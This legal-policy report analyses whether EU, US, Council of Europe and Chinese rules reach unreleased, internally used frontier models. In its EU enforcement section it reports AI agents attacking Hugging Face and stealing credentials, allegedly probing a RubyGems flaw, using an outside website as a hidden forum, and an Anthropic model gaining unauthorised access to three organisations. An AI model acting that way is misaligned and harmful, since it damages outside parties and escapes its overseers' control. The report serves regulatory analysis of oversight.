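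With the premises corrected, the conclusion still holds for Colorado's law and the entries in Annex III that concern individuals, as long as nobody uses the lab systems to make decisions about people. It also holds for M-25-21, but for a different reason, which is that the memo doesn't bind the company.

### Whether the right to life closes the gap

A more ambitious objection appeals to the right to life. If an unreleased model could contribute to a large number of deaths, it threatens that right even if it never makes a decision about anyone, so a rights test ought to cover it. European human-rights law gives this objection some support. Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects the right to life, and the European Court of Human Rights has long held that a state must protect people from certain foreseeable dangers as well as refrain from killing them.

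*Osman v. United Kingdom* (1998) concerned a teacher who became obsessed with a pupil, wounded him and killed his father. The family argued that the police had ignored the warning signs. The court held that a state breaches Article 2 if its authorities knew or ought to have known of a "real and immediate risk" to the life of an identified person and failed to take reasonable steps to avoid it. It found no breach, because the police could not have known the danger was so immediate. This version of the duty is of little use against a lab model, which doesn't threaten an identified victim.

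In *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004), the European Court of Human Rights held that the duty to protect life extends to "any activity, whether public or not", that may put life at stake, and especially to dangerous industrial activities. States must regulate the licensing, operation, security and supervision of such activities. The case arose from a methane explosion at a rubbish tip in Istanbul in 1993, which buried nearby homes and killed 39 people, including nine of the applicant's relatives. An expert report had warned of this danger almost two years earlier. The duty applied even though nobody could have named the victims in advance and the tip involved no service to them or decision about them.

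The court went further in *Cannavacciuolo and Others v. Italy* (2025), a case about decades of illegal dumping and burning of waste near Naples, much of it by organised crime. It held that residents didn't have to prove the pollution had caused their own illnesses, and that scientific uncertainty about its precise effects didn't excuse the state from acting. The judgment could help someone argue that governments should regulate frontier AI before it has killed anyone.

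There are serious obstacles, though. In both cases, people had already died or lived with toxic waste for years, and the danger had a known location. The evidence of danger from lab models is thinner. The July incident seems to have done limited damage, and METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low. A court might well see the research agents as a speculative danger and the lab assistant as hardly a danger at all. The grid controller would be an easier case, since a long blackout can kill people in well-understood ways.

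The applicants would also have to show that they were victims. In *Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz v. Switzerland* (2024), the court found that Switzerland had done too little about climate change, but it rejected the complaints of four individual women because they hadn't shown that they were affected intensely enough. It let their association bring the case, largely because of special features of climate change, and decided it under the right to private and family life without settling whether Article 2 applied. A Dublin resident worried about a model in a nearby office would have trouble meeting the standard for individuals.

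Secrecy complicates the question of foreseeability. A state is responsible for what it knew or ought to have known, and governments know little about unreleased models. That ignorance might protect a government in court for a while, but it would become a weaker excuse after a public incident like July's, because the government would then have a reason to ask about such models.

Even a successful case would not bring a lab model within an existing AI law. The judgment would bind the state, which might then have to write new rules, but it would place no direct duty on the company. It also could not reach a lab in California, because the United States is not a party to the European Convention. Annex III leaves little room for a broader reading either, since the Commission can add new uses only within the areas already listed, and AI research is not one of them.

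The right-to-life argument is strongest under the Council of Europe's AI convention, whose test covers human rights in general and requires only a potential to interfere with them. A model that could plausibly help to kill people meets that test even if it makes no decisions about jobs or loans. But the convention largely excludes research on systems not yet available for use, and each state chooses how to address the risks from private companies. If Ireland ratified the convention, it could require safety reports on the lab assistant and the research agents, or it could decide that its existing laws were enough.

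## The EU AI Act's test of supply to the market

Annex III determines how heavily the EU regulates an AI system, but earlier provisions determine whether the AI Act applies at all. Those provisions come from European product safety law, under which a manufacturer's duties begin when it supplies a product to someone. That rule works well for toys and lifts, but a company that builds a model for its own engineers is both the manufacturer and the customer.

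### Systems and models

The Act has separate rules for AI systems and for general-purpose AI models. A model is the trained component. It becomes a system when its developer adds the other parts people need to use it, such as an interface. A company comes under the rules on systems if it places a system on the market or puts it into service, but under the rules on general-purpose models only if it places a model on the market.

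| Provision | Subject | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Article 2(1) | Whom the Act covers | (a) Providers that place systems or general-purpose models on the EU market, or put systems into service in the EU, wherever the providers are based; (b) deployers in the EU; (c) providers and deployers elsewhere, if people use the system's output in the EU |
| Article 3(3) | Provider | Develops a system or model, or commissions one, and places it on the market or puts the system into service under its own name, for payment or free |
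| Article 3(4) | Deployer | Uses an AI system under its own authority |
| Articles 3(9) and 3(10) | Placing on the market | The first supply for distribution or use on the EU market in the course of a commercial activity, for payment or free |
| Article 3(11) | Putting into service | Supply of a system for first use to a deployer, or "for own use in the Union" |
| Article 3(63) | General-purpose AI model | Can perform a wide range of distinct tasks; excludes models in use for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market |

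The words "own use" appear in the definition for systems and have no equivalent for models. An employer that writes its own hiring screener and starts using it in the EU has put a system into service, so the Act covers it. The same is true of a grid operator that builds its own controller.

If the Act covered the lab assistant as a system, few duties would follow, because the heavier duties for systems apply to high-risk uses and drafting memos isn't one. The duties that deal with dangerous capabilities are in the rules on models. Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If the model has "systemic risk" (roughly, a risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models), the provider must also evaluate it, reduce its risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. The question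 for a lab is therefore whether it can place a model on the market without giving anyone outside the company access to it.

### Four readings that would cover internal use

No article of the Act mentions internal deployment. In *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, Pistillo (2025) of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, sets out four ways to read Article 2(1) so that it covers internal use, but treats the question as open.

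The simplest reading relies on the words "own use". A developer that makes a system available to its own staff in the EU has supplied it for its own use and therefore put it into service. Pistillo points out that nobody yet knows how courts will interpret "in the Union". The lab assistant's servers might be in Oregon while the person using it is in Dublin. The Commission's Blue Guide, a handbook on EU product rules, says a product is put into service when the end user first uses it within the Union, which suggests that the person's location matters more than the servers'. The main limitation of this reading is that it covers systems but not models.

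Another reading stretches "placing on the market". The definition requires supply in the course of a commercial activity, which the Act doesn't define, so Pistillo borrows a meaning from elsewhere. The Blue Guide describes commercial activity as providing goods in a business-related context, and a 2023 EU regulation on products linked to deforestation includes goods for use in the trader's own business. On this view, a company that gives a model to its own engineers supplies it commercially, and the Act would cover the model as well as the system. But Pistillo concedes that most people don't mean this by putting something on the market. This reading would also leave almost no difference between placing on the market and putting into service, except for uses outside business. The drafters wrote "own use in the Union" in one definition and "use on the Union market" in the one before it, and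 a court would probably assume that they meant different things.

A company can also come under the Act as a deployer. The definition of a deployer doesn't require the system to come from someone else, so the AI company's Dublin office plausibly becomes one when it uses the lab assistant, even though the developers are in California. Pistillo suggests that EU-based staff might themselves qualify. This seems less likely, since employees use the assistant under the company's authority and not their own. However, the Act demands much less of deployers than of providers. Most of their duties concern high-risk systems, and none requires them to test a model for dangerous capabilities.

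Finally, Article 2(1)(c) could cover a system that nobody in the EU uses, if somebody in the EU uses its output. Pistillo gives the example of a foreign developer that runs a research system abroad and sends the results to its European staff. A company could avoid being covered in this way by keeping the results out of its European offices. It is also hard to say where an output ends. Suppose the research agents in California find a better training method, and the company uses it to build a chatbot that it sells in France. The chatbot has benefited from the agents' output, but if that made every French customer a user of the output, the Act would cover nearly all the AI behind every imported product.

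Only the market-based reading covers models directly, and it is the least natural of the four. Pistillo has a better argument for covering models, and it depends on the Act's preamble.

### Recital 97

A recital is a numbered paragraph in the preamble to an EU law that explains its articles. Recital 97 makes four statements that bear on internal models:

1. A provider's duties for a general-purpose model begin once it places the model on the market.
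2. If the provider builds its own model into its own system, and supplies that system to the market or puts it into service, the model counts as placed on the market.
3. The duties don't apply when a company uses its own model for purely internal processes, as long as those processes are not essential for providing a product or service to third parties and do not affect the rights of natural persons.
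4. General-purpose models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations".

*Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*, a commentary by the law firm Bird & Bird, calls the rule about building a model into one's own system a "hidden but significant legal fiction". The rule treats the model as supplied to the market even though nobody has supplied it. Pistillo argues that this fiction brings most internal models under the Act, because a model is of little use without an interface or tools, and a company has to build it into a system and put that system into service before staff can work with it. Pistillo adds that the opposite result would be perverse, because the Act would cover in-house systems based on weak, specialised models and leave out those based on the most capable ones.

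Weil, another law firm, starts from the exemption. It answers "Generally, no" to the question of whether the Act applies to a model that a company uses only internally, provided that the model meets both conditions. Weil and Pistillo are reading the same text, so the Act's reach over internal models depends largely on how often companies can meet those conditions.

The condition about people's rights is a rights-impact test, but it works in the opposite direction from Colorado's. Colorado's law doesn't cover a system until its output affects a decision about somebody. Under Recital 97, a model that a company has built into a system and put into service is already covered, and it can be exempt only if nobody's rights are affected. This works better for a regulator that can't see inside the company. The recital leaves open who must prove that no rights are affected, but EU courts generally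 interpret exceptions narrowly, and the company has the facts.

It is less clear what counts as affecting someone's rights. The EU treats data protection as a fundamental right, and an assistant that summarises emails routinely processes personal data. If that were enough, hardly any office use would qualify for the exemption and it would be pointless, so a court would probably require a more serious effect. An argument based on the right to life is stronger here than under Annex III, because the recital concerns rights in general rather than a fixed list of uses. But the company could reply that a model that might one day endanger people has not yet affected anyone's rights.

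The condition about essential processes matters at least as much for an AI company. Suppose its staff use the lab assistant to write code for a model that the company sells. The recital's wording concerns whether the *process* is essential, and a company can't provide a software product without writing the software. On this reading, programming is essential whether a person or a model does it. The company could argue that the assistant itself isn't essential, since its programmers managed without it a few years ago, but that argument is getting weaker because AI companies now rely on agents so heavily that they would struggle to keep up the same work without them.

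There has to be some limit on what counts as essential. A company can't provide a chatbot without paying its staff, but few people would call a model that runs the payroll essential to the chatbot. A sensible test would be whether the model's work goes into the product or into keeping it running, so product code would count but payroll wouldn't. A script that cleans up training data would be borderline, though it probably belongs with the product code.

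The European Commission has adopted much the same conditions in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), which give examples of placing a model on the market. Most involve a customer, who might download the model or reach it through a cloud service. In the last example, a company uses the model only in-house, but either a product or service for outsiders depends on that use, or the use affects the rights of people in the EU. This example supports the view that internal use can trigger the model duties, but it doesn't support Pistillo's broader suggestion that any business use places a model on the market.

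Guidelines show how the Commission intends to enforce the Act, but the EU's Court of Justice has the final say on what it means. Pistillo cites the court's judgment in case 215/88 for the principle that a recital can help interpret a legal rule, but the court also held there that a recital cannot itself be a rule. This is a problem for both sides, because the fiction and the exemption appear only in the recital. If a court disregarded Recital 97, it would have to rely on the definition of placing on the market, and under the ordinary meaning of those words most internal models would be outside the Act.

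### The most capable models

The last of the recital's four statements is about models with systemic risk. Under Article 51, these are general-purpose models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The lab assistant's training took six times that amount.

A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing this threshold or learning that it will. Under the guidelines, developers should estimate their training compute before the main training run starts, so the notice can be due before the model exists. The developer can try to rebut the presumption by showing that its model isn't among the most capable, but the guidelines don't allow it to do so by pointing to its safeguards. Tight internal security may well reduce the risk from a very capable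 model, but it doesn't change the model's classification.

In the recital, the sentence about systemic risk comes directly after the exemption for internal processes, which suggests that the exemption does not cover the most capable models. If so, the lab assistant's developer must meet the duties for systemic-risk models even if its staff use the assistant only to draft memos.

This inference faces two objections. The "relevant obligations" might still be only those of a company that has placed a model on the market, so the sentence would add nothing for an unreleased model. The Act's definition of systemic risk also requires a significant impact on the EU market, because of the model's reach or foreseeable harms that can spread "at scale across the value chain". That describes a widely sold model better than a secret one. The inference still seems stronger than the objections, because the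 sentence would have little purpose if it didn't limit the exemption before it, but one sentence in a preamble is limited support.

The guidelines narrow the problem considerably by treating everything that a developer makes from one main training run as the same model, including later versions. The duty to assess and reduce systemic risks continues throughout that model's life cycle. If a company sells a chatbot and gives its researchers a "helpful-only" version of the same model, the duty also covers the researchers' version. The serious uncertainty is about models that have not reached the market in any version.

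### The Code of Practice

Developers can show that they comply with the model rules by following the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) names Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the companies that have signed it. Meta has not signed it.

The Code's chapter on safety and security deals with internal use more explicitly than the Act does. Signatories promise to go ahead with developing, marketing or using a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. The word "using" extends this commitment to models that a developer uses without supplying them to anyone. The Code also lists the ability to automate AI research among the sources of systemic risk that signatories must consider.

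Signatories must also describe, in a report on each model, how they have used it and expect to use it, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. They must outline how they plan to develop the model over the next six months, including with the help of other AI systems. If the developer of the research agents released a successor to them, its report on the successor would have to give some account of the AI systems that would help improve it.

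These commitments are useful, but they apply only to models the Act already covers. If Kwon and Casper are right that the detailed report is due only when a model is placed on the market, the Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, might first learn about the agents from a report on a model they had helped to build. By then the agents would have finished much of the work that a regulator might want to ask about.

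### The lab assistant and the research agents

When the Dublin staff start using the lab assistant, its developer puts a system into service in the EU. Under Recital 97, the developer also places the underlying model on the market unless the exemption for internal processes applies. If the Dublin programmers use the assistant to write code for a product, the exemption probably doesn't apply. If the staff only use it to draft memos and summarise meetings, the developer can reasonably claim the exemption, though the sentence about systemic risk may remove it.

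The research agents are copies of the same model. Under the guidelines' account of the life cycle, the developer's duties attach to the model, so if the Dublin staff's use places it on the market, the developer must also assess the risks of using it as a team of a thousand research agents. The Dublin office mostly writes memos, but its use of the model could bring the agents in California within the Act. A company that planned ahead could avoid this by never giving the Dublin office access, though this would not make the agents any less dangerous.

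Without the Dublin office, the case for covering the agents is much weaker. The company might send the agents' results to Europe, but the Act would then cover the agents only as a system. The definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research before they reach the market, and designing training experiments is research. Recital 97 limits this exclusion to models whose *sole* purpose is research, development and prototyping, so a company that also used the model for memos would lose it. A company that trained a separate model just for research might keep the exclusion, without relying on the Act's general research exemptions in Articles 2(6) and 2(8).

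If the company plans to sell the successor, building it is surely essential to providing that product. If it keeps the successor for its own research, no third party receives a product from that work. The company could use each model to help build the next for several generations without meeting the condition about essential processes. Only the condition about rights would remain, and the agents don't make decisions about people.

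### A model for selected partners

A company can also give a model to a few outside organisations without offering it to the public. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations so that they could secure their software, in a programme called Project Glasswing. It restricted access because of a leap in the model's hacking ability, as Epoch AI recounted in June in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*

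Under the Act, supply doesn't have to be public or paid. If a developer gave such a model to a single bank in Frankfurt for commercial use, it would have placed the model on the EU market. The exemption for internal processes would not apply, because the bank is a third party. This seems right because, although limiting access to a small group of partners lowers the risk of misuse, the developer no longer controls everything that happens to the model.

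If a partner outside the EU, such as an American company, builds the model into a system and puts that system into service in the EU, the Commission's guidelines treat the model as placed on the EU market and its developer as the provider. The developer can avoid this by clearly and unequivocally excluding distribution and use in the EU, which makes the partner the provider instead. Weil advises American developers that want to stay outside the Act to put such an exclusion in their contracts.

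An American software company might also use the model in the United States to find and repair flaws in a program that it sells throughout Europe. Its European customers would receive the repaired program but not the model. With a suitable contract, the developer could probably stay outside the model rules, even though millions of Europeans would depend on the model's repairs.

### The AI Office's first enforcement test

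The duties for new general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. Models already on the market before then generally have until August 2027 to comply, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to enforce the duties by demanding documents and information, obtaining access to a model for evaluation and requiring a provider to reduce risks. The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

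In serious cases, the Office can also require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model from the market. This has no effect on a model that was never on the market, so the Office would have to rely on its power to require risk-reduction measures to deal with the research agents.

The Office has few people for this work. The Next Web reported just before the powers took effect that the responsible unit had 36 staff. Christoph cites a report by the organisation Pour Demain that recommends at least 160 by 2030. Help from outside the Office may matter more for internal models than for public ones, because customers can't complain about a model they have never seen. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) announced a secure channel through which people who work with AI providers can report possible violations.

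OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face raised the question of scope before the Office had its new powers. OpenAI reported the incident to the Office, but Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, doubts that the Act required it to. Hannes Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, argue that this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be.

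The disagreement partly concerns the harm. Article 55 requires providers of systemic-risk models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". As DLA Piper (2025) sets out, the Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to any of the following:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
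- serious harm to property or the environment

Nobody died in the attack on Hugging Face, which seems to have exposed only some internal datasets and service credentials, so OpenAI could reasonably have argued that it fitted none of these descriptions. But the theft of credentials might count as serious harm to property, and the datasets might have contained personal data. The Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, also sets a deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches. That favours reporting, although the code is voluntary and doesn't change the Act's definition.

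The definition also refers to a malfunctioning AI *system*, while the duty in Article 55 falls on providers of *models*. This mismatch is a weak reason to conclude that the definition doesn't fit the duty, because that reading would leave the duty with almost no content, and a model normally causes harm as part of a system. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* describes a reporting template that the Commission published specifically for systemic-risk models, so the Commission evidently takes the duty seriously.

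A more serious objection is that one of the models involved was an internal research prototype. In *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, Andrš (2026) argues that a company can't assume a model is outside the Act just because it stays in-house, and quotes OpenAI's finding that an "internal-only research model had the broadest confirmed role in the incident". If that model had acted alone, OpenAI's duty to report would have depended on the uncertain reading of Recital 97. But the incident also involved GPT-5.6 Sol. If that model was on the EU market, its use in an internal test was part of its life cycle, and OpenAI could not avoid the duty by pointing to the prototype's role. The argument for a duty to report would be much weaker if a later incident involved only unreleased models.

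OpenAI's decision to file a report doesn't settle the matter, since a company may report out of caution. According to act legal, the Commission has also said that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. OpenAI's other decisions suggest that it reads the duty fairly narrowly. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reported on 18 September that the company had filed no formal report about an episode in May, when its agents targeted RubyGems, an online software registry. Independent security researchers had revealed the episode and alleged that the agents tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI said that its agents had performed harmless tasks and retrieved public information, and that it could not confirm the allegation. It also filed no report about a German-language website that its agents had used as an improvised discussion forum.

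Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on 14 October that the Commission's AI Office had sent requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises the Euronews report, the requests concern the attack on Hugging Face and a separate case in which an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The Office had found that the documents the companies disclosed voluntarily were insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, said that the requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used.

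Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). The Office can make some progress without resolving that dispute. OpenAI and Anthropic both sell other general-purpose models in the EU, which makes them providers under the Act whatever the status of their prototypes, so the Office can ask how they secure and monitor the models they sell. A company that had never released a model could object that it wasn't a provider.

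The scope of the Act was still unsettled in the autumn. In a September briefing, Slaughter and May (2026) wrote that many of the issues most important to providers remained unclear. On 24 November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) still described the Commission as questioning the two companies. On 16 November, the AI Office had briefed the Act's Advisory Forum, which represents companies and civil society, on its enforcement work and presented a review of recent technical developments, including safety incidents and the automation of AI research.

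## China's test of service to the public

Chinese law is clearer about internal models than the EU AI Act, because China's main regulation on generative AI (systems that produce text, images and other content) explicitly excludes them. China has no general AI statute, but its regulators have written separate rules for particular technologies since 2022. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which also polices online content, has led most of this work.

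### Article 2 of the Interim Measures

The main regulation is the *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services), which the Cyberspace Administration of China issued with six other government bodies in 2023. Sun and Zeng, two legal researchers, describe it as China's first binding regulation on generative AI. It ranks below a statute, but companies have to follow it.

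Under Article 2, the Measures apply to anyone who uses generative AI to provide content-producing services "to the public within the territory of the People's Republic of China". The article excludes companies, industry associations, universities, research institutes and similar bodies that develop or use the technology but "have not provided generative AI services to the domestic public". A company can therefore train a very powerful model and stay outside the Measures if it provides the model only to its own employees, even ten thousand of them, or only to customers abroad.

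The Measures don't define "the public". They count a company as a provider if it offers its model through a programming interface, so it can't escape them by leaving the app to another firm. It is less clear whether they cover a company that gives a model only to selected partners, as Anthropic did in Project Glasswing. A Chinese developer could argue that a handful of banks is not the public, whereas in the EU, supplying a single bank would be enough.

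The exclusion was new in the final text. The law firm Han Kun's comparison of the two versions, *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》与征求意见稿对比* (2023), shows that the CAC's draft of April 2023 applied to developing or using generative AI products to serve the public, and that the final text dropped the word "developing". Because the draft also required service to the public, it probably didn't cover a model that nobody outside the company could use. A regulator might have argued that it did, but the final text rules that argument out.

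The closest thing to a Chinese defence of the exclusion comes from the same firm. In *平衡与发展* ("Balance and Development", 2023), Duan, Cai and Jin write that excluding research greatly reduces a company's compliance burden while it develops a model, and that excluding internal use reassures the many businesses that want generative AI to make their own work more efficient. They see both changes as part of a cautious, tolerant approach that encourages innovation.

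This is a good reason to exclude a clothing manufacturer that uses AI to draft emails, but a weaker one to exclude a company that spends heavily on training a frontier model and could easily afford to write a safety report. The regulators could have spared small developers with a threshold based on training compute, but Article 2 contains no thresholds.

Once a company serves the public, the Measures also apply to some of its earlier work. Article 7 requires providers to use training data from lawful sources, and Article 19 lets the authorities ask providers how they trained their models. If the research agents chose the training data for a successor that the company then launched as a public chatbot, the company would have to account for that data, but not for whether the agents could have broken out of their test environment.

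### Public opinion and social mobilisation

Under Article 17, a provider must also carry out a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the CAC if its service to the public has "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capacity". In *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析* (2023), the lawyers Xie and Zhao call these two steps the core regulatory requirements for generative AI products.

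The phrase comes from 2018 rules on the security of online services. The rules apply it to forums, blogs, chat groups, short videos, live streams and any other online service that gives the public a channel for expressing opinions or can mobilise people to take specific action. The provider must assess such a service at launch, when new technology significantly changes what it does, and when its user numbers grow sharply.

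A service meets the test if it has the capacity to influence people, so the regulator doesn't have to show that it has changed anyone's mind. This makes the test quite broad for public chatbots. But an assistant that only employees can use doesn't give the public a channel or mobilise anyone. If the company used the assistant to write posts for a social network, the network would have labelling duties for the posts, but the company would still not have to assess the assistant.

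China's other main rules on algorithms have a similar public-facing scope. The recommendation rules, in force since March 2022, cover algorithms that rank, select or personalise content. The deep-synthesis rules of January 2023 cover synthetic text, images, audio and video. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, both apply to technology that companies use to provide internet information services in China. The labelling rules of September 2025 require providers to mark AI-generated content. They apply to services already under the other three sets of rules, with the same exclusion for organisations that don't serve the domestic public.

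This kind of supply test is easy to enforce because a public service has to reach its users. Xie and Zhao recount that on 31 July 2023, a leading app store removed nearly 100 apps offering ChatGPT-related services because they lacked the necessary licences. Mills (2026) reports in *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026* that the CAC has more recently penalised the video editor Jianying and the image generator Jimeng AI for labelling violations. Anyone can open these apps and check for a label, but an internal model isn't in an app store and outsiders can't inspect its output.

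Regulators were still extending the public-facing approach in 2026. New rules on AI companions require a security assessment when a provider launches a service, makes major technical changes, or passes one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users, according to a University of Cologne blog. In July, the CAC proposed a revision of the State Council's regulation on internet information services. The draft would require security assessments for services with public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capacity, according to *涉网络AI、未成年人保护等 新管理办法草案征求意见* (2026), a report from the state broadcaster CCTV. If adopted, it would put the test into a higher-ranking regulation.

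### Why the rules need an audience

The CAC supervises what people in China can read and post online, and the test of opinion and mobilisation was designed for social media. From that point of view, a chatbot with millions of users resembles a large forum because it might spread forbidden content or help people organise. Article 4 of the Interim Measures first requires providers and users to uphold "core socialist values" and bans content that incites subversion or undermines national unity. It covers discrimination, intellectual property and personal privacy later.

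This purpose applies only when a model's output has an audience. If an unreleased model writes a subversive essay and only three engineers read it, the essay does not threaten public order.

Rights-impact tests have a different purpose from China's public-service test, but both assume that a system affects people outside the organisation using it. Colorado's law applies when an organisation makes a decision about a person, and the Chinese test applies when a system serves a public that can read, post or organise. A public chatbot that makes no decisions about anyone therefore falls under China's rules but not Colorado's. An employer's in-house hiring screener falls under Colorado's law but not China's public-service test, though China covers it through a separate rights-impact test in the Personal Information Protection Law of 2021. That law lets a person demand an explanation of an automated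 decision that has a major effect on their interests, and refuse a purely automated one.

The research agents have neither kind of audience, but a concern for social order can extend beyond public services. The regulators chose a test that suits harmful content but works badly for harmful actions. Article 1 of the Interim Measures gives national security as one of the Measures' aims, and an unreleased model that breaks into a hospital's network could threaten security without publishing anything.

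### Rules that could reach unreleased systems

The Cybersecurity Law, a statute, gained an article on AI when its amendments took effect on 1 January 2026. The article commits the state to supporting AI research, improving ethical norms and strengthening risk monitoring and safety supervision. It doesn't mention release or the public, so it could justify future rules on internal models. But it gives tasks to the state, not to companies. The safety organisation Concordia AI concludes in *AI Safety in China #23* that the revision "does not create new binding obligations for AI developers".

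The older parts of the Cybersecurity Law do bind companies. They require network owners and managers to protect their networks, and they forbid anyone to break into someone else's. These provisions would be relevant if the research agents attacked another company from inside the lab, even though nobody had released the agents. It is unclear whether the company would have broken the ban on intrusion if none of its staff ordered or foresaw the attack, and the law doesn't require the company to test the agents for dangerous capabilities beforehand.

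Ethics review is more promising because it applies to research itself. Under trial measures that the Ministry of Science and Technology and other bodies issued in 2023, organisations must review research that involves people, their personal data or laboratory animals. They must also review other research that could create ethical risks for life and health, the environment, public order or sustainable development. Organisations that do AI research in ethically sensitive areas must set up a review committee with at least one member from outside the organisation.

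Some research also needs a second review by experts whom the authorities convene. The list includes the development of models that can mobilise public opinion and of highly autonomous decision-making systems for situations that pose safety or health risks. The CAC often uses the ability to mobilise public opinion as a test, and here it applies before anyone launches a service.

The research agents might need an ethics review under these terms. They are highly autonomous, and a mistake in their work could endanger people if it led to an attack on another company. But the company could argue that running training experiments is ordinary software work with no particular risk to health or public order. The company is also the first to judge whether a review is necessary, which is a serious weakness if nobody outside knows the agents exist.

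China added ethics-review regulations specifically for AI in 2026, as Concordia AI reports in *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. These regulations strengthen the case that legal duties can apply to AI research before it produces a product. But an ethics committee that checks whether a project treats people fairly might never check whether a model can escape from its test environment.

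The AI Safety Governance Framework deals with loss of control much more directly, but it is voluntary. TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, issued it under the CAC's guidance. Version 2.0, released in September 2025, names loss of control as a risk. According to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, it contains more than 30 measures covering research, deployment, operation and use. During research, for example, developers should be able to return to an earlier version of a model.

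TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) replaced that version in September 2026. Its preface says that AI shows signs of improving itself at an accelerating rate, and warns that the speed and direction of progress might exceed what people can foresee and control. It also has a chapter of guidelines for research and development and an appendix on managing the risks of agents. These come much closer to addressing the dangers of the research agents than anything in the Interim Measures.

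A company can legally ignore the Framework, but doing so might be unwise. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at China University of Political Science and Law, told CCTV in *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) that regulators can use it as a ruler to measure companies against. This gives the Framework some influence over developers that need the regulator's goodwill to launch public products, but less over companies that do only internal research.

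Parts of the testing regime are also unfinished. In *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Wang Zhiwei of the CAC's data and technology centre said that China still needs regular professional testing for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components and weak safety guardrails. These tests matter as much for internal models as for public ones.

The other 2026 measures on agents mostly concern consumers. On 6 November, the industry ministry issued a notice about phones, tablets and wearable devices with pre-installed agents. The notice calls for risk assessments and controls on the permissions that agents can use (Zhou, 2026, *工业和信息化部：加强智能体终端设备进网管理*). A few days later, *智能体安全互联有了自律公约* (2026) reported a voluntary pact among twenty organisations, including Huawei, Tencent and Alibaba, on trust and on connecting agents to one another. A standards body has also published a report that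 describes eleven threats from agents and proposes eight new standards, but proposed standards aren't binding.

### The test systems in a Chinese company

If a company in Hangzhou had developed the lab assistant and the research agents but never offered either to the public, its training compute and revenue would make no difference under the Interim Measures, although they matter under some American and European rules.

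| Chinese instrument | Legal force | Lab assistant | Research agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim Measures, including the public-opinion test | Binding | Not covered | Not covered |
| Recommendation, deep-synthesis and labelling rules | Binding | Not covered | Not covered |
| Personal Information Protection Law | Binding | Covered when it handles personal data | Covered only if their experiments use personal data |
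| AI article of the Cybersecurity Law | Statute, but gives duties to the state | No duty on the company | No duty on the company |
| Network-security duties in the Cybersecurity Law | Binding | Cover the network it runs on | Cover the network, and possibly an attack on others |
| Ethics-review measures of 2023 | Binding, on trial | Could cover its development; probably not its office use | Plausibly covered |
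| Governance Framework 3.0 | Voluntary | Covered | Covered |

The binding rules that most directly mention AI models cover neither system, and the instrument that fits them best is optional. The rules would still not cover them if the company also sold a public version of the same model. Under the EU's guidelines, duties can extend from a public version of a model to an internal one, but the Interim Measures regulate a service, so filing a public chatbot with the CAC does not bring the thousand copies in the company's research department under the Measures.

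### Chinese debate about unreleased models

Chinese commentators have noticed the problem, though they sometimes discuss it as a fault in foreign law. Zhang Ying's article *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* ("When 'unreleased AI models' come into the law's view") appeared on the technology site Huxiu on 3 September 2026, soon after OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face attack. Zhang argues that the EU AI Act has a structural gap because its duties for models depend on whether a model has been placed on the market. Zhang says European lawmakers pictured a finished, static model, whereas developers keep building on existing ones. A model still in testing, on Zhang's argument, may already be able to do serious damage.

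Zhang isn't reassured by Hugging Face's decision not to seek compensation. Hugging Face had its own security team, could withstand the incident and had a business relationship with OpenAI to protect. If a similar escape hit a hospital or an air-traffic system, the victims would be members of the public who couldn't tell where the harm had come from. Zhang also notes that several of the models' actions would have been crimes if a person had done them.

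As a remedy, Zhang proposes a new legal category, the "quasi-provider", for a company that trains or tests a model before releasing it. A quasi-provider would have to monitor the model's written reasoning, isolate its test network with two layers of protection and report security incidents. Because outsiders can seldom trace exactly what went wrong inside a lab, the law would presume the company was at fault unless it could show otherwise. These duties would fall on the company and not on individual engineers, who may each have done their job correctly.

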